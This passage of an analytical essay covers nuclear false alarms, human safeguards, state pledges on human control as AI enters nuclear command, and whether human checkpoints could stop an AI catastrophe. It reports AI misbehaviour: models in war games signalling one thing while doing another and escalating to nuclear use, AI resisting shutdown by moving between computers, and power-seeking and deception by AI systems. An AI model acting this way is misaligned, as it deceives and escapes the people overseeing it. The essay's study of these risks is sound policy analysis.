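| 02:39 | The Pentagon calls a conference; a screen soon shows 220 missiles that have already landed |
| 02:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
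| 02:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a higher-level conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific forces' airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

A chip costing less than fifty cents had failed. NORAD constantly checked its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failed chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the line check itself produced false reports of an attack. Its officers could not see the problem because they had no screen showing what NORAD was sending.

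Within minutes, officers at every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers differed between posts and fit no pattern that an attack would produce. Yet the incident lasted 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that the Pentagon's officer called the higher-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, because the conference set off further military steps.

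Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause. Strategic Air Command had its crews start their engines again, although everyone now knew that the system was producing false messages. The command stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference had ended. The officers were following procedure, and Podvig suggests that a checklist with an option for distrusting the equipment might have helped.

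The 1979 alarm was potentially more dangerous. Its simulated attack was realistic and appeared on screens at several command posts at once. Officers saw no strange or conflicting numbers to make them suspicious, which left the sensors as their only strong check.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. His task was to report what the satellites had detected, and he could not launch anything. Arab News therefore overstated his power in September 2026 when it repeated the popular version, in which his decision prevented a mistaken retaliatory strike.

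The computer had already passed the alarm up the chain automatically. At least three more levels of command would have assessed it, and only the top level could have acted. Soviet plans at the time also required nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before a launch. The worst likely result of a mistaken report was a preliminary command, which would have readied the forces to receive a launch order. Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, also describe this as the step that Petrov may have averted. It would have been dangerous in a very tense year, and he deserves credit for helping to prevent it.

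Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He was right that the alarm was false, but his reasoning relied on an assumption about American plans, and the simulated attack of 1979 would have looked real by the same test. The satellites had mistaken sunlight for missile launches because of an unusual alignment. According to armscontrol.ru, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite the next year to watch the American missile fields from a second angle. That was probably a better safeguard than relying on another officer to make the same judgement. The story depends heavily on Petrov's own recollections, although some semi-official Russian histories mention the alarm.

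On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message did not reach the radar operators, who saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers tracked the rocket until it was clear it was not heading for Russia.

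This alarm arose because a letter was not passed on, and it ended after a few minutes of waiting. The launch and the notification are well documented, but how close Yeltsin came to a decision is much less certain. The claim that he came close relies on his own statement and later interviews, and he may have wanted to look in command while fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya. Good relations with the United States probably helped, as calm relations had in 1979.

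### Does the record show that the system works?

After the 1980 alarms, Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter to expect more but said that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that "the total system worked properly", because people had correctly evaluated the false information the machines produced.

The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), where he compared two theories about dangerous technologies. One holds that good training and plenty of backups can make an organisation highly reliable. The other holds that accidents are bound to happen in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly, and that backups can make matters worse by adding complexity. Sagan thought the nuclear record fitted the second theory better.

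One of his examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis, when a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Another case is the bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968. Its crew had been circling above a warning radar so that, if headquarters lost contact with the radar, they could report whether it had been attacked or had broken down. If the bomber had hit the radar station, headquarters could have lost contact with both at once, which would have looked very much like an attack.

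Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) also argues that the world has been lucky. It credits individuals with preventing disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying procedures or political guidance. The Pentagon officer who did not call the emergency conference in October 1979 fits this description. But the false alarm of June 1980 ended without anyone having to disobey, and it is risky for an organisation to depend on disobedience, because someone might also disobey in a way that causes a disaster.

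Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that none came very close to nuclear war, because the people in charge were nearly always careful. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, points out that nuclear-armed states have gone through many crises and wars without using the weapons. He thinks the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban missile crisis.

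Tertrais is right that most of these incidents, certainly Petrov's, were several steps from a launch. But when the first officer catches a false alarm, nobody learns whether the next officer would have caught it. Few alarms reached the higher levels. According to figures Hart and Goldwater collected for January 1979 to June 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and adjustments, and 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four incidents led to the next level of conference, which brings in senior officers, and none led to the last, which brings in the president.

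If the 147 cases were similar and independent, the absence of disasters would suggest that the system fails in less than about 2% of such cases, using the usual 95% confidence limit. For the four higher-level conferences, the same limit is 53%. For the president it is 100%, because there were no trials. The record is therefore strong evidence that duty officers handle ordinary alarms reliably, but almost no evidence about the president, who can order a launch.

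### When safeguards fail together

Optimists often count the barriers between a false alarm and a war. Suppose there are five, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the probability that all five fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

Suppose that any false warning convincing enough to get past the first barrier also gets past the other four. All five then fail about one time in ten, so the last four add almost no protection.

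Real systems lie between these extremes, but even a small chance of shared failure greatly raises the overall risk. If one warning in a hundred is convincing enough to fool everyone, the overall chance of failure is at least one in a hundred, however well the barriers work on the other ninety-nine. That is a thousand times the figure for independent barriers.

In August 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. The missiles posed little danger of exploding. Several crews should have noticed the warheads, but none did, apparently because each assumed that someone else had checked. Five or six careful people checking independently would have been very unlikely to all miss them.

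Political tension could weaken every human barrier at once. In 1979 officers doubted the warning partly because an attack seemed unlikely, and in a crisis they would all have had less reason to doubt it. Sagan also worries about a false alarm that coincides with a real Soviet missile test. Such a coincidence is plausible. In March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, one of the four higher-level conferences concerned real missiles that Soviet submarines had fired in training.

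Separate sensors protect against this better than additional people looking at the same screen. After June 1980, NORAD changed the format of its test message and installed a display of what it was sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, in most circumstances, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors before alerting the bombers. These were sensible repairs, but in 1985 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that false events were still occurring. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, thought that plans to launch while under attack had meanwhile weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation of the attack.

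### Experiments on people as deciders

No president is known to have faced a false warning of a full-scale attack, so Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built a virtual-reality simulation that puts volunteers in the president's position. Sensors indicate incoming missiles, officers explain the options, and the volunteer has about fifteen minutes to decide. Most volunteers chose to launch nuclear weapons.

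This suggests that people under time pressure tend to pick from a menu of attack plans rather than do nothing. It is weak evidence about real presidents, because the volunteers knew that nobody would die and may have felt that they were expected to launch. A real president could also question advisers they know. But presidents, too, would be facing the choice for the first time, and some have reportedly spent very little time rehearsing it.

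Other experiments test whether people feel a strong moral aversion to nuclear weapons. In 2015 Sagan and Benjamin Valentino of Dartmouth College asked a representative sample of several hundred Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started by attacking an American ship. An invasion to end the war would kill 20,000 American soldiers. The alternative was a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians. Nearly 60% of respondents approved of the nuclear attack, and approval was about the same when the researchers raised the civilian deaths to 2 million.

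In an earlier experiment with Daryl Press, they asked Americans whether to destroy a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory with a nuclear or a conventional strike. Fewer than a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both would work equally well, but about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. People seem to dislike nuclear weapons mildly and to overcome that dislike when the weapons look useful.

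These surveys asked about the deliberate first use of nuclear weapons, not use by mistake, and the members of the public who answered them bore no responsibility for the result. Truman stopped the atomic bombing in August 1945 after learning what it had done, and no leader has ordered a nuclear attack since, including some who were losing wars, so leaders may well be more cautious than the public. The surveys still undermine the idea that requiring a human decision protects against nuclear war simply because humans find using nuclear weapons unthinkable.

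### The yearly chance of nuclear war

In 2019, Luisa Rodriguez, then at the research group Rethink Priorities, estimated the annual probability of nuclear war at about 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. She combined the historical frequency (one nuclear war since 1945), surveys of experts and the predictions of practised forecasters.

In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled the risk of a nuclear war that begins when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They combined estimates of how often serious false alarms occur, how often these coincide with a crisis, and how likely leaders are to respond by launching. The resulting risk of such a war was on the order of 1% a year, with a very wide range. The likelihood of leaders launching was the weakest input, because no leader has ever faced that decision.

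In 2018 Baum and Barrett, with Robert de Neufville, extended the approach to fourteen ways in which a nuclear war could start, including deliberate attacks and the escalation of conventional wars. They also collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. They did not calculate a total probability of nuclear war, because the incidents alone do not show how likely each was to escalate. For example, two historians who agreed on every fact about B-59 could still give estimates as different as 1% and 30% for the chance of a nuclear explosion that day.

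The absence of nuclear war since 1945 narrows the range of plausible annual risks only a little. If the annual risk had been 1% throughout, the chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without a nuclear war would have been about 44%. At 0.38% it would have been about 73%, and at 3% about 8%. The record therefore counts against a risk as high as 3%, but does little to distinguish between the lower figures. A 1% annual risk means a better than even chance of a nuclear war within seventy years.

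These estimates also cover the whole system, including deterrence, diplomacy and luck, so they can't isolate the contribution of the person who gives the order. On the public evidence, people have been good at rejecting false warnings when they had a few minutes and independent information that contradicted them. Nobody knows how a president would respond to a false warning that every instrument supported.

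Secrecy makes the record harder to interpret. The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that the known close calls are biased and incomplete, and can at best give a lower bound on the risk. Governments also have little reason to publish alarms their officers dismissed easily, so some of the missing cases would be reassuring. Most of the known cases are American, and far less is publicly known about China, India, Pakistan and Israel. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate, but little is public about what its commanders considered during the few minutes the missile was in the air.

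## Is the human decision being kept as AI enters nuclear command?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons as their armed forces adopt AI. Some of these promises cover only the decision to use a weapon, so they allow software to interpret the warning, judge what the enemy is doing and draw up the options before a leader decides.

### What governments have promised

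In a joint paper to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement when they met in November 2024, affirming the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

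An officer who judges whether a radar reading is a missile is informing the decision, and a crew that turns its keys is executing it. The 2022 wording requires people to be involved in both tasks, but under the 2024 wording software could do both, provided that a human leader gave the order in between.

The table is based on the statements that the Arms Control Association has collected. It has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

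| State | Promise | Steps it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2026) | Warning and advice, the decision, and carrying it out |
| Britain | "Human political control" at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems use (2022), plus the joint paper | The decision, and the other steps through the joint paper |
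| France | The joint paper, which it cited again in 2026 | Warning and advice, the decision, and carrying it out |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" (2026) | No particular step |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024); humans take "ultimate responsibility" (2025) | The decision, and responsibility for the result |
| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" stay under human control (2026) | Decisions |
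| Pakistan | Support for "meaningful human control" over decisions to use the weapons | The decision |

Even the wider promise leaves a gap, because "critical" has no agreed definition. A government could decide that sorting satellite data is not critical, since an officer looks at the results afterwards.

The American wording has also changed. In its October 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's report to the 2026 treaty review conference dropped those four words and added "in all cases". Read strictly, the new wording would be satisfied by a single person somewhere in the advisory process. The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation of the old policy, and the change may just be loose drafting.

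Congress concentrated on the steps after the president's order. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which the Arms Control Association quotes, makes it US policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a presidential order to use nuclear weapons. This means a person must act before a weapon fires, and failing to object is not enough. The section protects the role of launch crews but leaves open who or what should interpret the warning on which the president acts.

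American diplomats have been less consistent. The State Department's 2023 draft declaration on the responsible military use of AI included the broad "informing and executing" language, but the published version left it out, according to a speech by the Arms Control Association's director, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026).

The wider wording appeared again in September 2024, in a document from a summit on military AI in Seoul. GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024) reports that 60 of the 100 countries present endorsed the document and China did not. Two months later, Xi and Biden agreed on the narrower wording. China may want to keep the option of automated warning or advice, but the Seoul document dealt with military AI in general, so China may have objected to something else in it.

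China's white paper of November 2025 promises that humans will take "the ultimate responsibility". Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, because people can be responsible for something they did not choose. The paper also calls for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control, which is a stronger requirement, but the stated purpose is to prevent unauthorised actions.

Pakistan uses the phrase "meaningful human control". Russia has objected to putting that phrase into international agreements because it has no clear legal definition. Russia is right about the lack of a definition, but the phrase "a decisive role" is no clearer.

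### How the nuclear states voted at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico had proposed. The resolution goes further than the Biden–Xi sentence. It demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons, and invites them to tell other countries how they carry out those policies.

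The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear weapons state supported the resolution (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea cast six of the nine votes against it (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025), and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

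Britain and France therefore opposed a text that takes note of their own promise of human control. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation, but about a second, more general resolution on military AI. The delegation said that resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The same worry may also explain the US vote on the nuclear text.

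Resolution 80/23, which is not binding, also contains things that nuclear-armed states tend to resist for reasons unrelated to AI. It opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and it invites governments to discuss some of their most secret systems in public. A vote against it is therefore poor evidence that a government plans to let a machine launch missiles, and better evidence that it does not want the General Assembly to set the standard.

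The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026. That October, an Indian delegate told the UN that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed on a "peace declaration" reaffirming that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war. AsiaOne's *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (2026) also mentions pledges on reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the legal immunity of state officials. None of these pledges concerns AI, although Trump said he and Xi had discussed it over dinner. The leaders could easily have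 repeated the Biden–Xi sentence with Russia's name added, but AsiaOne's account gives no sign that they did.

### What software can do before the decision

In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps to analyse and interpret large streams of data. His predecessor had said in October 2024 that advanced AI provides "decision advantage". Kimball quotes both men as evidence that the armed forces are moving quickly. Strategic Command has many duties besides launching missiles, so the statements don't show how far AI has entered nuclear warning and planning.

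Suppose AI is used throughout nuclear command. One program selects which of several thousand sensor readings the duty officers see. Another estimates a 93% chance that a submarine has launched a missile. A third gives the president three possible responses, ranked by how much of the enemy's force each would destroy. The president thinks hard and picks the second. The government has kept its promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but software has determined almost everything the president knew when making it.

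Two Cold War false alarms suggest what could go wrong. In June 1980, officers distrusted a false warning partly because its numbers made no sense, but the simulated attack that caused the false alarm of November 1979 looked realistic. A modern AI system's error might well look realistic too, since these systems are good at producing plausible, consistent accounts even when they are wrong.

Using AI to merge different sources into one picture is a particular worry. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, warned in 2025 that this "may create false confidence" among leaders. Officers caught the earlier false alarms by noticing that one source showed an attack and another did not. If they see only the combined picture, they may not know that the radar and the satellites disagree. An armed force could therefore keep all its officers in the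 loop but lose the check they provided by comparing sources.

Kimball is also concerned that a president with little time to act might receive a list of strikes that an algorithm has adapted to the latest intelligence. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, would make the president more likely to choose one of them. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he adds that such a list may omit the more creative responses that a person would think of. Prepared war plans are much older than AI and already steer presidents towards attacking, but officers and lawyers have months to argue about them, whereas nobody would have examined an option that a program composed three minutes earlier.

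Promises about nuclear command also don't cover AI elsewhere in the armed forces. If AI became good at finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, a country that relied on hiding them might fear losing its weapons and fire early in a crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat such tracking even if the AI is far more intelligent than people. The paper replies that unfounded fears could still make governments quick to fire. A human would then give the order, as promised, but would do so because of what the other side's AI might be able to do.

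### The case for AI in warning

Supporters of AI in nuclear command argue that it could improve the human decision. If software cut three minutes from the analysis of a warning, a president with less than ten minutes to decide could have three more to think.

Software could also catch some errors that people are slow to act on. The June 1980 alert went on for half an hour after NORAD reported that its sensors showed nothing. A program that compared the screens with the sensors could have shown the mismatch at once and kept showing it. A more capable system might recognise a research rocket or debris falling out of orbit from its path alone.

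Some writers go further and hope AI would be less subject to the emotions and misperceptions that distort human judgement. Rendall and colleagues accept that delegating to AI could make decisions more rational. The example of Captain Savitsky, shouting in an overheated submarine, shows why the idea appeals.

They also give several reasons for doubt. AI abilities advance unevenly, so a system that outperforms people at most tasks might still miss something any officer would grasp. Adversaries can manipulate AI systems with carefully chosen inputs. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, has argued that software built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. And no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so engineers can train and test warning software on missile trials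 and simulations, but not on recordings of a real nuclear missile attack.

Even a real improvement in accuracy could partly cancel itself out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning system would detect any real attack and also produces ten false alarms a century. If officers wrongly treat one false alarm in a hundred as real, the expected number of such mistakes is

10 × 0.01 = 0.1 per century.

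Better software then cuts the false alarms to one a century. If the officers' judgement stays the same, the expected number of mistakes falls to 0.01. But officers who have learned that the system is nearly always right will be more inclined to believe it. If they now accept one false alarm in ten, the number is

1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per century,

and the improvement has achieved nothing. They would not be foolish to trust a better system more. The trouble is that the few remaining false alarms would be the ones that fooled both the software and the people who relied on it.

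The case for AI therefore seems strongest where the software looks for faults and shows officers where their sources disagree, and much weaker where it tells them what to conclude. The argument about time also depends on whether governments leave the minutes they save to the president or adopt plans that require a faster response. Kimball expects speed to crowd out human oversight. The history of launch on warning gives him some support, because governments chose to shorten the time for deciding when they adopted it.

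### Why the promises are hard to check

Past arms control treaties limited things that inspectors could count. Kimball proposes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty freeze their strategic launchers at present numbers, which are fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia and about 550 for China. He points out that countries could verify this remotely with their own intelligence. Satellite photographs of missile silos, however, would not show whether launch software requires a person's authorisation.

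Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about AI in general, which is harder to count than planes or missiles and whose abilities researchers still measure badly. Command software is also hard to inspect because programmers can remove an approval step in an afternoon and restore it before the next inspection. An inspector who read the code would also need proof that the computers in the bunker run the same version. Giving a rival this much access would help it find weaknesses in the network that carries launch orders, so a government would have reason to refuse whether or not its code requires human approval.

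Seeing an officer at a screen with a button marked "approve" wouldn't tell an inspector whether the human decision has been kept, either. To learn whether the officer's approval is an enforced requirement, the inspector would have to know what happens if nobody presses the button. Judging whether it is a real decision would also require knowing how much time the officer gets and what the screen shows.

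Kimball proposes "firebreaks", automatic barriers that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear use without human approval. He wants AI that helps with early warning to stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and he would rule out AI-assisted software for choosing nuclear targets. He also wants governments to report regularly to a standing group of experts, and in his later article he adds independent audits.

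Physical separation is the best of these proposals. It would enforce the promise, at least by preventing a warning system from launching weapons directly, and checking that a cable is missing is easier than checking code. But a person would still read the warning and give the order, so a false but convincing warning could still lead to a launch. The ban on targeting software and the reports to experts are meant to address that problem, but both depend on governments being honest about systems they keep secret.

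### Why a government might give up the decision

Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep its promise under pressure. They cite the Soviet Union's partly automatic Perimeter system as a precedent, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind their rivals. A country that fears a first strike would kill its leaders has an obvious motive to arrange for retaliation without them.

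States may also have an offensive motive for automating launch. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, argued during the Cold War that a government could make such a threat credible by creating a risk it did not fully control. An automated launch system would be an extreme case, because it would fire when its conditions were met and the enemy could no longer hope that the leader would back down.

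Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, two American political scientists, tested this idea in experiments on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia and was making nuclear threats. Some read a vague threat, some an explicit threat that people would carry out, and others a threat tied to an automated launch system. The researchers found that automation could make the threat more credible and participants more willing to back down.

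Including real legislators makes this better evidence than a survey of the public alone. But the MPs were responding to an imaginary crisis, without officials or allies to consult, and backbenchers would not make the decision in a real one. A government facing such a threat might also respond in ways the experiment did not test, such as attacking the automated system or building its own. The finding concerns how people react to a threat and doesn't show that any government intends to make one.

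Promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions have a weakness, because they ask governments to give up automation that might be useful to them as a threat. They still have some value, because an automated threat only works if the other side knows about it, and a government that wanted to use one would have to break its promise openly. Secret automation for retaliation would be much harder to detect, but it would also deter less. Because software is hard to check, a government could also falsely claim to have automated its weapons, and its enemy would have to decide whether to believe it.

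### AI models in simulated crises

In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had early AI models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude and Meta's Llama 2, lead imaginary countries in a war game. The models tended to escalate and sometimes used nuclear weapons. They were so much weaker than later systems that the study is now mainly of historical interest.

Payne (2026) repeated the exercise in *AI Arms and Influence* with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which played rival nuclear powers in disputes over borders, scarce resources and the survival of a regime. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that, each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The action did not have to match the signal, and sometimes it didn't. The available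 actions ranged from surrender and diplomatic protest to full-scale nuclear war.

News reports often repeated the study's finding that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, or 20 of 21. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) correctly states that this counts every game in which at least one tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for the battlefield, was used. The figure does not measure how often the models chose nuclear weapons within a game or how many games ended in the destruction of cities, and full-scale nuclear war was rare.

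The university's own summary can seem confusing, because it gives the 95% figure and also describes crossing the tactical threshold as less common than making threats. Both can be true, because a game offers many opportunities. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, or nearly 16 each. If there were a 17% chance of nuclear use on every turn, independent of the others, the chance of at least one use in a game of average length would be

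1 − 0.83^15.7 ≈ 0.95.

The 17% figure is only an illustration, because real turns are not independent and one nuclear strike makes another more likely. It shows that a model could decline to use nuclear weapons on most turns and still use them in nearly every game.

That result is still alarming, because one use could be enough to start a catastrophe. The models could also have given ground in several ways, up to complete surrender, but they did so in none of the 21 games, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

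How far this applies to real nuclear command is uncertain. No model in the study was connected to weapons or advising an actual government, and a model that plays a leader in a story may behave differently from one that an official asks for advice. The sample of 21 games between three models is also small, and developers have since released newer models. The results are most relevant to the lists of options that worry Kimball. If a model with these tendencies drafted the president's choices, it might leave out concessions or rank them last, and a promise that a human will make the final decision would not prevent that.

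The games also don't show that the models are more dangerous than people. Most of the human volunteers in Weiner and Kütt's virtual-reality simulation chose to launch, and they were also playing a game that included nuclear options. A fair comparison would have experienced officials play through Payne's crises under the same rules, with the same chances to concede.

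## Must people also authorise each step towards an AI catastrophe?

Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons. Optimists about AI rely on the broader claim that an AI system could threaten everyone only if people first built it, kept it supplied and gave it control over something dangerous, and that people could refuse at each step.

### The checkpoints argument

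This claim appears mostly in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out as premises so that they could test it. Slightly shortened, the argument is:

1. A superintelligent AI system would have to pass several checkpoints before it could threaten humanity.
2. The checkpoints include whether people build it, whether they give up control of the resources it needs, whether they fully automate the economy, whether they give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether they shut it down when it becomes a threat.
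3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

In *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker imagined a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" and advised people not to build one. Herman Kahn also advised against building his hypothetical doomsday machine, and nobody is known to have built one. But a doomsday machine would have no use except to threaten destruction, whereas companies build AI systems because they are useful and could build a dangerous one without meaning to.

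According to Swoboda and colleagues, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that a superintelligent system would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. Only a fully automated economy would end this dependence, and people could reconsider many times before creating one. A system that controlled weapons of mass destruction could kill large numbers of people sooner, but it would first need access to those weapons.

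In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would have a last chance to stop a dangerous AI because they would notice that the computers had turned on them and start switching them off, according to Gizmodo. He described the AI repeatedly moving to other computers before people could reach them, but dismissed this as a film plot. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use. In December 2024 he said that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it", according to Fortune (2024). When his interviewer asked whether such a system could resist, he said that somebody had better have a hand on the plug, Quartz reported. He still seems to think that people could switch off a dangerous system, but no longer seems to think that they can wait until they notice a problem.

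The argument's one real strength is that if every checkpoint is necessary for a catastrophe, people need to hold only one of them to stop a given system. But they have to do this for every dangerous system anyone builds, and under the third premise they have only an opportunity to do so.

### Making AI systems earn their access

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a stronger case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI will probably become more capable without limit, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They would rather stop capable systems from acquiring great power than try, as many safety researchers do, to make sure that a very powerful system would have good aims.

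They expect organisations to do this as a normal part of business, by requiring a system to do well on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

They also expect careless companies to lose money. Uber had to sell its self-driving car unit, which was notoriously lax about safety, and Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo, partly because it lost its licence. The Cruise example supports their case for regulation at least as well as their case for markets, since a regulator took the licence away.

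Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison for civilian AI than nuclear weapons are. Nuclear power had no arms race because accidents mainly hurt the country that had them and turned its public against the technology. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so their optimism does not apply to the AI that governments are introducing into nuclear command.

The weak point is the idea that systems earn trust, because good behaviour on minor tasks is evidence about important ones only if the system behaves the same way in both. A bookkeeper who plans to steal a million pounds may handle the petty cash honestly for years. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading AI models, but regard it as an engineering problem, which developers can work on by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems to help. They may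 be right, but the safety of the arrangement would then depend on how well developers can detect deception, and no one can judge that from a system's record on minor tasks.

### Tools and agents

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI can make decisions and come up with ideas by itself, whereas knives and bombs do not choose whom to kill. Earlier inventions gave people more power because people always decided how to use them, he argues, but AI might not increase human power in this way.

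Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts an AI emergency with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid the people cleaning it up. An AI system with the wrong objective might well try, because most objectives are easier to achieve with more power and without interference. Checkpoints that work against an inert hazard could therefore fail against a system that looks for a way round them. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes further, describing superhuman general-purpose AI as "a second species of intelligence" and not a tool at all.

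Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of thinking. In a later explanation of their view, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, because they wanted to oppose the habit of treating AI as an exception. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that they too quickly conclude from AI's gradual effect on society that it resembles past technology. The objection is sound, because a new kind of agent could also spread slowly.

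Whether an AI system is a tool or an agent also depends on how people set it up. The same model is close to a tool when it answers questions in a chat window and close to an agent when someone gives it a command line and a week to reach a goal. This helps the optimists, because turning a tool into an agent takes a human decision, but people have good commercial reasons to make it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that close oversight is costly and can defeat the purpose of an agent, which is to work without supervision.

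### The stages side by side

An AI system goes through stages that roughly match those of a nuclear weapon.

| AI stage | Closest nuclear stage | Who decides for AI | What that person approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Build | The developer's managers | A system whose abilities they cannot fully predict |
| Use internally | Test | The developer's staff | Work inside the company, including research on the next system |
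| Release | Deploy | The developer | Use by customers, or by anyone at all if it publishes the weights |
| Connect to tools | Put on alert | Each customer | Access to email, software, money or machinery |
| Act | Order and fire | The agent, unless its user insists on approving each action | Steps that the agent selects |

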